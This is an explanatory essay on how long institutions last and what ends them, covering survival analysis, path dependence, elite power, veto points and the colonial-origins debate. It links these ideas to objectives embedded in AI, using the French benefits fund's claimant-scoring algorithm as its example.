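# How long institutions persist and what overturns them, with implications for objectives embedded in AI

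## What it means for an institution to persist

Institutions are the rules that structure behaviour in a society and that people expect one another to follow, such as a system of land tenure, a constitution or an office's procedure for paying benefits. Economic historians, political scientists and students of public administration have tried to measure how long such rules last and what ends them. As governments and firms hand parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), an institution might come to pursue a flawed objective through AI systems, with people still formally in charge. The research on institutions bears on how long that objective would be likely to last and what would remove it.

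Nobody has a long record of AI systems in that position, so any answer has to reason by analogy from institutions that people ran themselves. That requires some care about what "lasting" means. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2022), in *Institutional change and institutional persistence*, point out that rules can constrain and coordinate people only if they are somewhat durable. Their main example, the Constitution of the United States, shows how little we learn from being told only that an institution persisted. It dates from 1788 and is still in force, but its provisions on slavery are gone and American politics today has little in common with that of the late eighteenth century. They therefore distinguish "institutional stasis", in which the same arrangement keeps reproducing itself, from "path-dependent change", in which the arrangement keeps changing but its starting point shapes where it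 goes. They think path-dependent change is often the more useful notion of persistence.

### Four things that can persist

An organisation is a body of people with a common structure, such as an agency or a firm. It applies formal rules that serve some objective, and together the organisation and its rules affect society. The organisation, the rules, the objective and the effect can each last longer than the others.

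In 1995 the US Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal transport regulator, and created a Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the commission's remaining functions. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, treats it as usual for another body to take over the work when Congress ends an agency. The *United States Government Manual* lists an older case, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which Congress founded in 1915 and closed in 1958 by the same act that gave its functions to the new space agency, NASA. One exception is the Bureau of Mines, most of whose functions ended when Congress eliminated it.

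Whether an agency has "died" in such cases depends on the definition, and Libgober (2023) regards definitions as the main difficulty in the long dispute over how durable agencies are. Has an agency ceased to exist if it is no longer a legal person but its former staff do the same work elsewhere? Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone does not count, nor does moving the whole agency into a larger one. This rule is sensible for studying the politics of reorganisation, as Lewis does, but it can mislead a study of objectives, because many agencies may be terminated while few of their functions end.

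A formal rule can also persist without having its intended effect. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution made it illegal to deny anyone the vote on grounds of race. It remained law throughout Jim Crow, the system of segregation under which the South disenfranchised its Black citizens anyway. Acemoglu and his co-authors also describe the reverse case, in which an objective outlived the law that served it. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery, but within a generation the Southern elites had brought back many of its economic practices and forced Black workers into low-wage, coercive labour on large plantations.

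A separate research literature studies lasting effects. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, describes a persistence study as one that measures a variable in the past and relates it to an outcome in the present or recent past. In one well-known example, Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages do better today on a range of outcomes, including less cheating in national mathematics exams, although the medieval communes no longer exist. *Historical Persistence* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2022) defines its subject as past causes whose effects last, whether or not the causes themselves survived. Voth also distinguishes studies that link a historical variable to a quite different modern outcome ("apples-and-oranges") from studies that follow the same trait, such as a prejudice, from one period to the next. Only the second kind comes close to measuring how long something itself lasts.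 If a study finds that a colonial labour system left poverty behind, it provides evidence about how durable the harm was but doesn't estimate how long the system lasted.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

Researchers measure how long institutions last using a method from medical statistics. They follow a group of institutions from a starting date and record when each one ends. The central quantity is the hazard rate, *h*, which is the probability that an institution ends in a particular year if it has lasted until then. The survival function, *S*(*t*), is the share of the original group that remains after *t* years. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, explains that the hazard describes the current rate of events, while survival reflects their absence up to that point.

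If the hazard is the same every year, each gives the other. In any short stretch of time a fixed fraction of the remaining cases ends, so the group shrinks in proportion to its own size, and the result is exponential decay:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

The half-life is the time by which half the group has ended. Setting *S*(*t*) to one half and solving for *t* gives ln(2)/*h*, or about 0.69/*h*. At a hazard of 2% a year, the half-life is about 35 years. A quarter of the group is left after 70 years and about one case in seven after a century. The mean lifetime, 1/*h*, is longer, at 50 years, because a few very long-lived cases pull the average up.

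| Yearly hazard | Half-life | Share left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 61% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 2% | 35 years | 14% |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.7% |

Small differences in the yearly hazard matter a great deal over a century. But someone who watched a single institution for ten years could hardly tell a hazard of 0.5% from one of 2%, since the institution would most likely survive in either case.

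A half-life assumes that an institution's risk of ending stays constant, which is a simplification. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of termination for US federal agencies between 1946 and 1997 rose until about five years after an agency started work and then fell. A half-life would understate the risk around that age and overstate it later.

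Lewis quotes the political scientist Theodore Lowi for the common view that the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to go on surviving. The hazard can fall with age because agencies grow stronger as they gather allies and resources, or because the weak ones have already closed. Suppose half of a group of offices has a constant hazard of 10% a year and the other half a constant hazard of 1%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After twenty years most of the fragile offices have closed, and the average among those still open has dropped to about 2.3%, although no office has become any safer. Long survival is therefore good evidence that an institution was sturdy, but weak evidence that time made it so.

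### Several causes of ending

Most institutions can end in more than one way. A new government may abolish a programme, a court may strike it down, or the money may run out. If these causes work independently of each other, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*h*₁*t*) × exp(−*h*₂*t*) × exp(−*h*₃*t*) = exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃)*t*)

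The total hazard is the sum of the separate hazards, *h* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃. Suppose a programme faces a yearly risk of 1% from a change of government, 0.6% from the courts and 0.4% from lack of money. The total is 2%, which gives a half-life of about 35 years. Securing the funding permanently would lower the total to 1.6% and raise the half-life only to 43 years. Making the programme immune to changes of government would halve the total to 1% and double the half-life to 69 years.

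Removing one risk makes an institution last much longer if its other risks are small. If a programme's other risks come to only 0.1%, removing the same 1% risk lengthens its half-life from 63 years to 693. This arithmetic underlies worries about lock-in, the state in which some feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Lock-in requires the total risk to be close to zero, so it cannot happen while even one sizeable cause of ending remains.

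The calculation's weak point is its assumption that causes are independent. Causes often occur together, as when a lost war brings down a government and empties the treasury, or have an effect only in combination. In Lewis's data, a change of majority in the House of Representatives endangered agencies mainly when the White House had also changed party and the same party held both. When causes depend on each other in this way, a measure that seems to block only one of them may block several.

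### Cases still running and cases forgotten

Studies of institutions often end while some of the institutions still exist. Lewis followed agencies created after 1945 until the end of 1997, when, by his count, 38% of them still existed. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning that the researcher knows only the minimum lifespan. Leaving these cases out makes lifespans look too short. For example, a study might follow ten offices for twenty years from the year they all open. Six close, at an average age of ten, and four are still open at the end. Using ten years as the average lifespan would ignore the four that lasted longest. The better method counts every year in which an office was at risk of closing. The six contribute 60 years and the four contribute 80, so there were six closures in 140 office-years, which gives a hazard of 4.3% a year and a mean lifespan of about 23 years.

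Even the better method assumes that the survivors will end one day. Lewis concedes that some agencies may never end, and he tested how much this matters by adding invented histories in which his surviving agencies lived another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of his explanatory variables shrank but stayed statistically significant. The assumption is a minor technical issue for ordinary agencies but a more serious limit for anything that might last indefinitely, because a study of fifty years holds almost no information about how its cases would behave in year 300.

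Survivorship bias, which arises when a researcher looks only at what still exists or at a sample that favours it, pushes estimates the other way. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study, which did much to spread the belief that government agencies are practically immortal, drew on agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973. Lewis objects that this method misses short-lived agencies, such as any agency that Congress created in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also notes that people know the old agencies that survive, while few remember the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board. The US Constitution is likewise a poor guide to how long constitutions last. The newly independent countries of South America also adopted constitutions, often on the American model, and Acemoglu and colleagues observe that later ones have replaced them all.

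### Embedded objectives

An embedded objective is a goal or measure that an institution pursues through software or AI systems, so that it is applied without anyone deciding afresh. France's national family-benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), which heads 101 local offices that pay 13.8 million households, uses one daily in a statistical model that ranks claimants for checks. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the current version is designed to identify the households most at risk of an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. It uses logistic regression, which gives each characteristic of a household a fixed weight and combines the weights into a probability. The characteristics include income, but Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address to limit the risk of discrimination.

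The offices' stated mission is to pay each household exactly what it is due, and checks sometimes find that a household has received too little. But the model targets overpayments. Once that choice is in the software, it shapes the ranking every time the model runs.

People formally remain in charge. An official decides whether to open a check and may weigh other information. Cnaf says the cases that the model selects account for under 1% of all checks, or 6.5% of the 2.5 million that inspectors carried out on documents or in person in 2024, which is still roughly 160,000 checks. But the official decides only whether to check a particular household, not whether large overpayments are the right thing to search for. Even that discretion may be more limited than it looks. The minutes of the fund's ethics committee, which Cnaf (2025) published, record a warning that the procedure could legally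 count as an automated decision, despite the official's involvement, if the score proves decisive.

The fund and its critics disagree about whether the objective is flawed. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that is suing the fund with 24 other organisations, says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that low income, unemployment and disability benefits have all raised a claimant's score. According to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, the fund replies that benefits which depend on frequent income declarations produce more errors, so a model without them would miss the cases where mistakes are most common. Both claims can be true, because the model may predict overpayments well and still concentrate checks on the poor.

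The fund's objective is older than its current model, which came into use only in January 2026. The previous model, from 2018, was based on data from 2015 to 2017, and in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* a lawyer for the group describes versions from 2011 and 2014. Deputies who tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale trace the practice to 2010. On these dates, the fund has used at least four models in about fifteen years and has ranked claimants for checks throughout. Measuring how long the models lasted would give a half-life of a few years, but would show little about how long the objective lasts.

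The possible endings differ in the same way. A new version from Cnaf replaces the software but keeps the aim. The deputies' amendment would have gone further by requiring random checks wherever there was no sign of fraud, regardless of income or benefits. The claimants want the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm, and their case was still pending in January 2026. The French scheme was then about fifteen years old and still running, so in a survival study it would be a right-censored case.

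## What keeps an institution in place

France's family-benefits fund has replaced its scoring model several times but has continued to rank claimants to decide whom to check, so the software alone does not explain why the practice lasts. Social scientists have described several mechanisms that can keep an institution going, and each breaks down under different conditions. For example, a reform that would end a rule people follow out of habit may fail to end a rule that a powerful group profits from.

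### Increasing returns

An arrangement has increasing returns if the benefit of keeping it grows as more people use it or as they use it for longer. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied how this affects the adoption of new technologies. In a simple version of his model, offices choose one after another between two filing systems, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and an office gains 3 points if it gets the system it prefers. It also gains 1 point for every earlier office that chose the same system, because it can share files and trained staff with those offices.

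The offices arrive in random order, and at first each takes the system it prefers. Once A is four offices ahead, even an office that prefers B does better with A, so every later office chooses A. On average one system gets that far ahead after 16 choices, and which one it is depends on the order of arrival. Reversing the outcome then takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. Persuading an office that prefers B to choose it takes just over 1 point when A leads by 4 and more than 17 points when A leads by 20.

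Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, carried Arthur's ideas over to political science. He illustrates the role of chance with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. A run might begin like this:

| Draw | Urn before the draw | Chance of red | Colour drawn | Share of red afterwards |
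|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 red, 1 black | 50% | red | 67% |
| 2 | 2 red, 1 black | 67% | red | 75% |
| 3 | 3 red, 1 black | 75% | black | 60% |
| 4 | 3 red, 2 black | 60% | red | 67% |
| 5 | 4 red, 2 black | 67% | red | 71% |

The first draw from the urn moves the share of red by 17 percentage points and the fifth by about 5. Once the urn holds 100 balls, each draw moves the share by less than one point, so it settles down. But it has no tendency to return to a half. With three red balls and one black, red has a 75% chance of rising to 80% and a 25% chance of falling to 60%, so its expected share stays at exactly 75%. Early draws therefore have a lasting effect, whereas a few early heads hardly affect the final proportion in a long series of coin tosses. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four, and if the first two are red, it does so seven times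 out of eight.

The urn is a special case because its share can settle anywhere between zero and one, whereas the offices in the filing example all end up choosing the same system. Pierson thinks models with only two possible outcomes are probably closer to many path-dependent processes in society.

Arthur named four features that produce increasing returns, and the economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions have all of them. Pierson extends the argument to politics. Set-up costs are high, since founding a party or an agency takes money and effort that its members need not spend again if they keep it. People get better at working a procedure as they use it. They benefit from coordinating with others who follow the same rule. They also adapt their expectations, so a donor or activist who fears backing a loser will join the party that others seem likely to join, which helps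 that party win.

As evidence, Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. She found 58 since the 1830s, and 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades. These figures show that large associations can last, but the count includes only groups that had already grown very large, so it leaves out those that failed young. It also cannot separate increasing returns from simpler explanations, such as members continuing to like what the association did. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that scholars now apply the term to almost any process for which someone can claim evidence of increasing returns.

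If the main obstacle is coordination, a government can sometimes remove it by making everyone switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system, which individual traders could hardly have arranged among themselves. He adds that switching costs were fairly low there. An order to switch helps much less where people have spent years learning skills that the new arrangement would make worthless.

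### Power

While increasing returns can preserve an institution that nobody particularly wants, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, study one that a small group strongly wants. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) lists their model among the work behind that year's economics prize. The model distinguishes formal power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise.

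The model has a small elite, such as landowners, and a much larger group of citizens who work for them. In every period, both groups can spend money on informal power, for example by paying bribes, capturing a political party or funding paramilitaries. Chance then determines how well the citizens organise. The side with more total power sets the labour rules for the current period and chooses between democracy and dictatorship for the next. Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power.

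Suppose there are ten landowners and 1,000 workers, and each worker produces 1 unit. In a competitive labour market, the workers earn all 1,000 units and the landowners get nothing. Under labour repression, output falls by a tenth and the two groups each get half of the rest, which is 0.45 units per worker and 45 per landowner. Each worker loses 0.55 units from repression, while each landowner gains 45, about 80 times as much, so only the landowners find it worthwhile to spend on informal power.

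Now the country becomes democratic, which adds 50 units to the workers' power. If one unit of spending buys one unit of power, the landowners can cancel this by spending 5 more each. In general, a landowner's spending under democracy (*u*<sub>D</sub>) exceeds spending under dictatorship (*u*<sub>N</sub>) by

*u*<sub>D</sub> − *u*<sub>N</sub> = *η* / (*φM*)

where *η* is the power that democracy gives the citizens, *φ* is the power that one unit of spending buys and *M* is the number of landowners. They go exactly this far because the price of informal power and the prize for winning are the same in both regimes. It therefore pays to stop spending at the same balance of power, and the chance of labour repression stays the same although the constitution has changed.

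This complete offset, which Acemoglu and Robinson call "invariance", depends on restrictive assumptions. If money buys less influence in a democracy than in a dictatorship, the landowners offset only part of the change. The exact result also fails if each extra unit of influence costs more than the last. The weaker conclusion still holds that a group which loses formal power has a reason to buy informal power in its place. In a variant of the model, overthrowing a regime is harder than influencing its economic rules. The result can be a "captured democracy", which lasts but adopts the elite's preferred labour rules even more often than a dictatorship would.

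Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the return of coerced plantation labour in the American South after slavery ended. Landowners used their informal power to restrict workers' movement and intimidate them with violence. Formal rules have also changed rapidly elsewhere without a matching change in the economy. The Dominican Republic, for example, had 15 constitutions between 1844 and 1896 (Acemoglu 2009, *Marshall Lectures 1*). These cases fit the model but do not test it against other explanations. The model also assumes that the same people remain the elite throughout, but Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in several countries, including Bolivia and Mexico, new elites took over and continued the old elites' practices.

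The mechanism stops working when the elite gain too little from informal power. Competition for workers reduces what landowners can gain from repression, and protection against violence or party capture makes their spending less effective. If democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, that can also discourage the elite from resisting. A moderate advantage may instead lead the elite to spend more against democracy, because it makes democracy worse for them.

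For this reason Acemoglu and Robinson favour reforms that change political and economic rules together. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and abolished trading monopolies and other privileges. The reforms that followed the American Civil War ended slavery and gave Black men the vote, but they left Southern landowners with many ways to control politics. More effective reforms did not come for almost another century.

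### Veto points

An institution may also last because changing it requires too many people to agree. A veto point is a stage at which an actor can stop a change by refusing consent, and the political scientist George Tsebelis calls such actors veto players. Suppose three parties must all agree on a weekly benefit. They prefer €30, €45 and €70, and each accepts only changes that bring the benefit closer to its own figure. If the benefit is now anywhere from €30 to €70, it cannot change, because the first party blocks any increase and the third blocks any cut.

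Adding a fourth party that wants €50 makes no difference, but adding one that wants €90 extends the range of deadlocked amounts up to €90. The effect of veto players therefore depends on how far apart their preferences are as well as on how many there are. A change in circumstances can also end the deadlock. If prices double, a benefit of €50 buys only what €25 used to buy, and all the parties want to raise it.

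Politicians often create veto points deliberately. Pierson's examples are unanimity requirements in the European Union and the several supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. He draws on the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that an agency's founders expect their opponents to govern one day, so they may build a structure that even the founders cannot control. Rulers also sometimes gain by restricting themselves. A king who gives parliament control over taxation can convince his subjects that he will not seize their earnings, and the economy may grow faster as a result.

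Veto points protect whatever outcome takes effect when the veto holders can't agree. A permanent law stays in force during a deadlock, but a programme that needs a new vote every year would lapse. Adding an expiry date to a law therefore means that its supporters need every veto holder's consent to keep it, whereas before its opponents needed that consent to repeal it.

### Beliefs from parents and schools

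People may keep an institution because they learned early in life that it is right or natural. Pierson argues that political beliefs have increasing returns. Forming a view of how politics works takes effort, people share it with those around them, and they tend to accept information that confirms it and filter out the rest. The results of a policy often appear late and have many causes, so experience does little to correct mistaken beliefs.

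Beliefs that children take from their parents might fade slowly, even after schools start teaching the opposite. Suppose four children in five take a belief from their parents and the fifth takes whatever the school teaches. As long as parents and schools agree, the belief persists without anyone having to test it. If all schools switch to teaching the opposite, the share of believers falls by a fifth in each generation and halves in about three generations, or nearly 80 years. If only half the children followed their parents, the share would halve in one generation.

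These proportions are invented, and real children also learn from friends, employers and the news. But the calculation shows why a new curriculum can take decades to affect an institution that depends on beliefs passed down in families. The result depends heavily on how strongly parents influence their children, which a researcher would have to measure for each belief. Even a belief that fades slowly does not guarantee that the institution lasts, because people can lose the power to enforce a rule they still approve of.

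### Institutions that fit together

Few institutions work alone. North described an "institutional matrix" in which organisations adapt to existing rules and then encourage further rules that suit them. In his example, people in a society whose institutions reward piracy will invest in becoming good pirates. Pierson sees the same process in the "varieties of capitalism" research into why rich countries keep different economic systems despite competing in the same world market. One answer is that a country's ways of training workers, financing firms and settling wages each work better alongside the others.

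Two institutions can keep each other in place even when a country would gain from changing both. Suppose firms pay for long apprenticeships and labour law discourages workers from changing jobs. The apprenticeships are worthwhile for firms because the workers stay. Suppose also that this combination is worth 10 points to the country, short training with a flexible labour market is worth 12, and either mixture of the two is worth 6. Changing both institutions would gain the country 2 points, but a minister who reforms only training or only labour law makes it 4 points worse off.

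A coordinated reform can overcome this obstacle if somebody has authority over both areas. The same dependence that makes complementary institutions hard to reform separately can also make them collapse together. If a court strikes down the labour law, firms begin to lose the workers they have trained and may soon stop offering apprenticeships. This is one more reason not to treat the risks to complementary institutions as independent.

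### The objection that people correct costly errors

Several of these mechanisms imply that a society can get stuck with an inferior arrangement. The economists S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that this should rarely happen. By Pierson's account, they do not consider a choice inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time, even if people regret it later. They are concerned with errors that people could have corrected for a net gain.

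Suppose a better technology would bring benefits worth 150 and switching to it would cost 100. An investor who can capture enough of the benefits will finance the switch and make a profit. If switching would cost 200, it makes sense to keep the old technology. Patents, property rights and capital markets help investors profit from improvements that take a long time to pay off, so an inferior technology should rarely survive when replacing it would be worthwhile. Critics also deny that a superior technology lost in the best-known examples of path dependence, such as the QWERTY keyboard and the victory of VHS over Betamax video recorders.

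Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products. He objects that unavoidable errors still matter for explaining why societies took different directions, even if they give policymakers little to act on. Many benefits also go to people other than the investor, as when a new firm makes a region more attractive to its suppliers and competitors. Nobody can patent a better constitution or sell shares in it. Markets need property rights and courts before they can correct anything, so they cannot be relied on to supply those institutions.

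Pierson argues that the pressure to correct errors is even weaker in politics. An inefficient public agency seldom faces a competitor that can take its clients, and voters find it hard to tell which policy caused a bad result. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, declined to address Social Security's long-term finances because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A reform that costs 100 this year and brings in 15 a year from the third year would pay for itself within a decade, but a politician who faces an election in two years sees only the cost.

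In the example of the landowners, repression leaves the workers 550 units worse off and the landowners 450 better off, so the workers could offer 500 for its abolition and both sides would gain. Even if everyone knew this, they might fail to reach a deal, because nothing would oblige the workers to keep paying once the landowners had given up their power. A change that would benefit both sides therefore needs a way to enforce the bargain, and the existing institution may prevent that enforcement.

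Together, these replies make it plausible that bad institutions often survive, but they don't establish how often. Pierson himself warns that hypotheses about path dependence are hard to test, because they involve sequences of several events and researchers usually have few countries to compare. Long survival alone therefore doesn't show whether an institution is efficient or a mistake. To call it a mistake, a researcher has to identify a better alternative, estimate how difficult it would be to change to it, and explain why nobody has done so.

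### Institutions that undermine themselves

Pierson argues that these mechanisms sustain an institution only until something erodes or overwhelms them. The cause is often external, such as a war or an economic crisis. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, argues against explaining stability and change separately. A theory that explains them together must also allow for causes of change inside the institution.

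*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) starts from the idea in game theory that an institution is self-enforcing when each participant does best by following it as long as the others do. Whether this holds depends on background conditions, such as how rich the participants are. Greif and Laitin call a condition a "quasi-parameter" if people take it as fixed from day to day but the institution slowly changes it. An institution reinforces itself if these changes let it survive in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

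In a simple example, two clans share a port under a truce. Each earns 3 units a year while the truce holds. A clan that breaks it seizes *T* units that year, but from the next year on, both clans earn only 1 unit a year. If each clan values income a year from now at 60% of the same income today, keeping the truce is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, and breaking it is worth *T* + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = *T* + 1.5. The truce therefore holds as long as *T* is no more than 6.

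Suppose that peace makes the port richer, so that *T* starts at 5 and rises by 0.05 a year, while each clan's yearly income stays at 3. After twenty years *T* reaches 6, and soon afterwards one clan attacks. The truce has enlarged the prize for breaking it, without any outside intervention or change in either clan's character. If peace had led the clans to intermarry and made war between them more painful, the same twenty years could have made the truce safer.

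This example assumes that the clans treat the prize as fixed each year. If they could foresee its growth, each would have a reason to strike before the other, and the truce might fail much earlier. An observer who recorded only the clans' behaviour would see two decades of peace and might conclude that the hazard was close to zero. The observer would have to measure the port's growing value to see the danger.

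## Colonial institutions and inherited legal systems

A few decades of evidence reveal little about how long institutions last, so economists who study persistence often look back over centuries. Many of them study former European colonies, because the empires imposed different rules on different places and later withdrew. In the best-known work of this kind, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) argued that institutions founded by colonial rulers still explain much of the income gap between rich and poor former colonies.

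### Settler mortality

Countries that protect property tend to be richer. Acemoglu and colleagues measured protection with a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investors were from expropriation (government seizure of their assets), averaged over 1985 to 1995. Across 64 former colonies, one more point goes with about 68% more income per person. But this doesn't show that secure property makes countries rich. Rich countries may be able to afford better courts, or something else, such as climate, may affect both property protection and income. The analysts who assign the scores may also rate rich countries too favorably.

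An instrumental variable, which affects the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause, can help separate these explanations. If an emperor had drawn lots to decide which colonies received secure property rights, a later income gap between winners and losers would have to come from the property rights, because the draw could not have affected income in any other way. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that disease sorted colonies in a similar way.

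Europeans avoided settling in places where they expected to die. About half of the early British settlers in West Africa could expect to die within a year. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for them, and Britain sent them to Australia instead. Where Europeans settled in large numbers, they demanded the rights they knew from home. Australian settlers pressed for jury trials and elected representation until Britain gave way. Where few Europeans settled, colonial governments concentrated on extracting wealth. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60% of their income in the 1920s and 1930s.

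The argument also requires these differences to last after independence. Latin American governments, for example, kept Spain's monopolies and trade regulations for most of the nineteenth century. A government that inherits a system for extracting wealth can use it at once, whereas independent courts and limits on its own power would cost money to build. Colonisers had often left daily administration to a small local elite, which had the same kind of reason to keep the system as the landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In the settler colonies, people who had invested in land and businesses had a reason to defend the rules that protected those investments.

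Acemoglu and colleagues tested each link of this chain separately:

| Link | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| From settler mortality to the European share of the population in 1900 | 31% |
| From the European share in 1900 to limits on the ruler's power in 1900 | 46% |
| From limits on the ruler's power in 1900 to protection against expropriation in 1985–95 | 20% |

The last link, which concerns persistence, is the weakest. It also depends on a crude measure, because the researchers had no data for countries that were still colonies in 1900 and gave them all the lowest score. The comparison is therefore partly between countries that were independent by 1900 and those that were not. When the researchers instead used limits on the ruler in each country's first year of independence, they explained a similar share of the variation.

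To estimate the effect on income, they compared what mortality predicts about institutions with what it predicts about income. Suppose settlers died ten times as often in one colony as in another. On their estimates, the deadlier colony scores 1.40 points lower on protection against expropriation today, and the natural logarithm of its income is 1.32 lower, which means that it has only about 27% of the other's income. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the effect of one point of protection is

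−1.32 / −1.40 ≈ 0.94

in log income, so each point multiplies income by about 2.6. By this estimate, raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could bring as much as a sevenfold increase in its income in the long run. Chile was in fact more than 11 times as rich.

This estimate is larger than the simple correlation, which is equivalent to 0.52, even though the instrument is supposed to remove the part of the correlation that comes from rich countries being able to afford better institutions. The researchers attribute this to measurement error. Any single score captures only part of the institutions that matter, and random error in a score makes its effect look smaller than it is. When they used a different measure of institutions to correct for this error, they got 0.87, which supports their explanation.

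Disease could also have made countries poor directly, in which case the estimated effect of institutions would include damage done by malaria. The researchers reply that malaria and yellow fever, which caused most European deaths, were much less dangerous to adults who had been exposed to them since childhood. In Bengal and Madras, between 70 and 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers died each year, compared with 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers. The estimate also stayed statistically significant when they excluded either Africa or the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although it ranged from 0.58 to 1.28. Within Africa alone, mortality predicted institutions much less well.

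### The dispute over the mortality data

Few records exist of how many settlers died, so Acemoglu and his co-authors used death rates of soldiers, African labourers and Latin American bishops instead. Albouy (2012), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, objected that many of these rates don't describe the countries they stand for. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and his co-authors gave each of the other 36 a rate from somewhere they thought had similar diseases.

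The mortality rates for seven African countries all come from French military campaigns in western Mali. Mali's rate is 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers. A yellow fever epidemic killed 49% of a French force there in two months of 1878, and the researchers multiplied this by six to get an annual figure. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because it assumes that a new soldier replaces each one who dies.) Niger's rate of 400 comes from a later campaign in the same area, and the rate of 280 for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda comes from another. Albouy saw no reason to give these countries different rates based on campaigns in the same area, or to use Mali as a guide to Uganda at all.

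The Latin American figures rest on only 19 deaths among bishops, from which a historian had calculated death rates for three temperature zones. Acemoglu and his co-authors multiplied these rates by 4.25 to make them comparable with those of soldiers, because French soldiers in Mexico had died 4.25 times as often as bishops in the coolest zone. They then applied the results to 16 countries. The resulting rates for Mexico, Argentina and Chile are more than four times the rate for the United States, but the Mexican figure comes from soldiers at war in 1862 and 1863, while the American one comes from soldiers in a fairly peaceful decade.

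The difference between war and peace matters because soldiers on campaign often lacked clean water and shelter, and many died of typhoid and other diseases that had little to do with the tropics. Albouy found that the original study had used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and have weak property rights. This would make mortality in those countries look too high and favour the theory even if disease had no effect on institutions. For example, Algeria's campaign rate was 78.2, while the rate for nearby Malta was 16.3.

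He then checked whether mortality still predicted protection against expropriation. A strongly negative estimate in the table supports the theory. Standard errors are in brackets, and as a rough rule, an estimate within two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance.

| Data | Countries | Effect of log mortality | Effect after adjusting for latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | −0.61 (0.17) | −0.52 (0.19) |
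| Without rates from other countries | 28 | −0.59 (0.19) | −0.42 (0.22) |
| Original, adjusting for campaign and labourer rates | 64 | −0.45 (0.18) | −0.39 (0.20) |
| Both changes | 28 | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.21 (0.25) |
| Both changes, with new data from the original researchers | 34 | −0.41 (0.20) | −0.30 (0.21) |

The estimate hardly changes when Albouy only removes the borrowed rates, but it weakens considerably when he also adjusts for another factor, such as latitude. This is a particular problem for the income calculation, which divides mortality's effect on income by its effect on institutions. If mortality lowers both log income and the institutions score by 0.5, the effect of institutions on income is 1. If it lowers the score by only 0.1, the effect is 5. If mortality's effect on institutions could be zero, the data cannot rule out an arbitrarily large effect of institutions on income.

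The larger values have absurd implications. Mexico has less than a third of the income of the United States. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, an earlier version of his critique, Albouy (2008) calculates that, with an effect of 2, equally secure property rights would make Mexico more than 40 times as rich as the United States.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a reply published with Albouy's comment, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) objected to discarding almost 60% of their countries. They argued that the extensive information nineteenth-century armies, doctors and life insurers had collected about where Europeans died supported the mortality rates they had assigned. They also rejected the distinction between campaigns and peacetime, because soldiers in both marched, lived close together and were exposed to mosquitoes and dirty water, and few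 of the campaigns involved much fighting. They said Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases.

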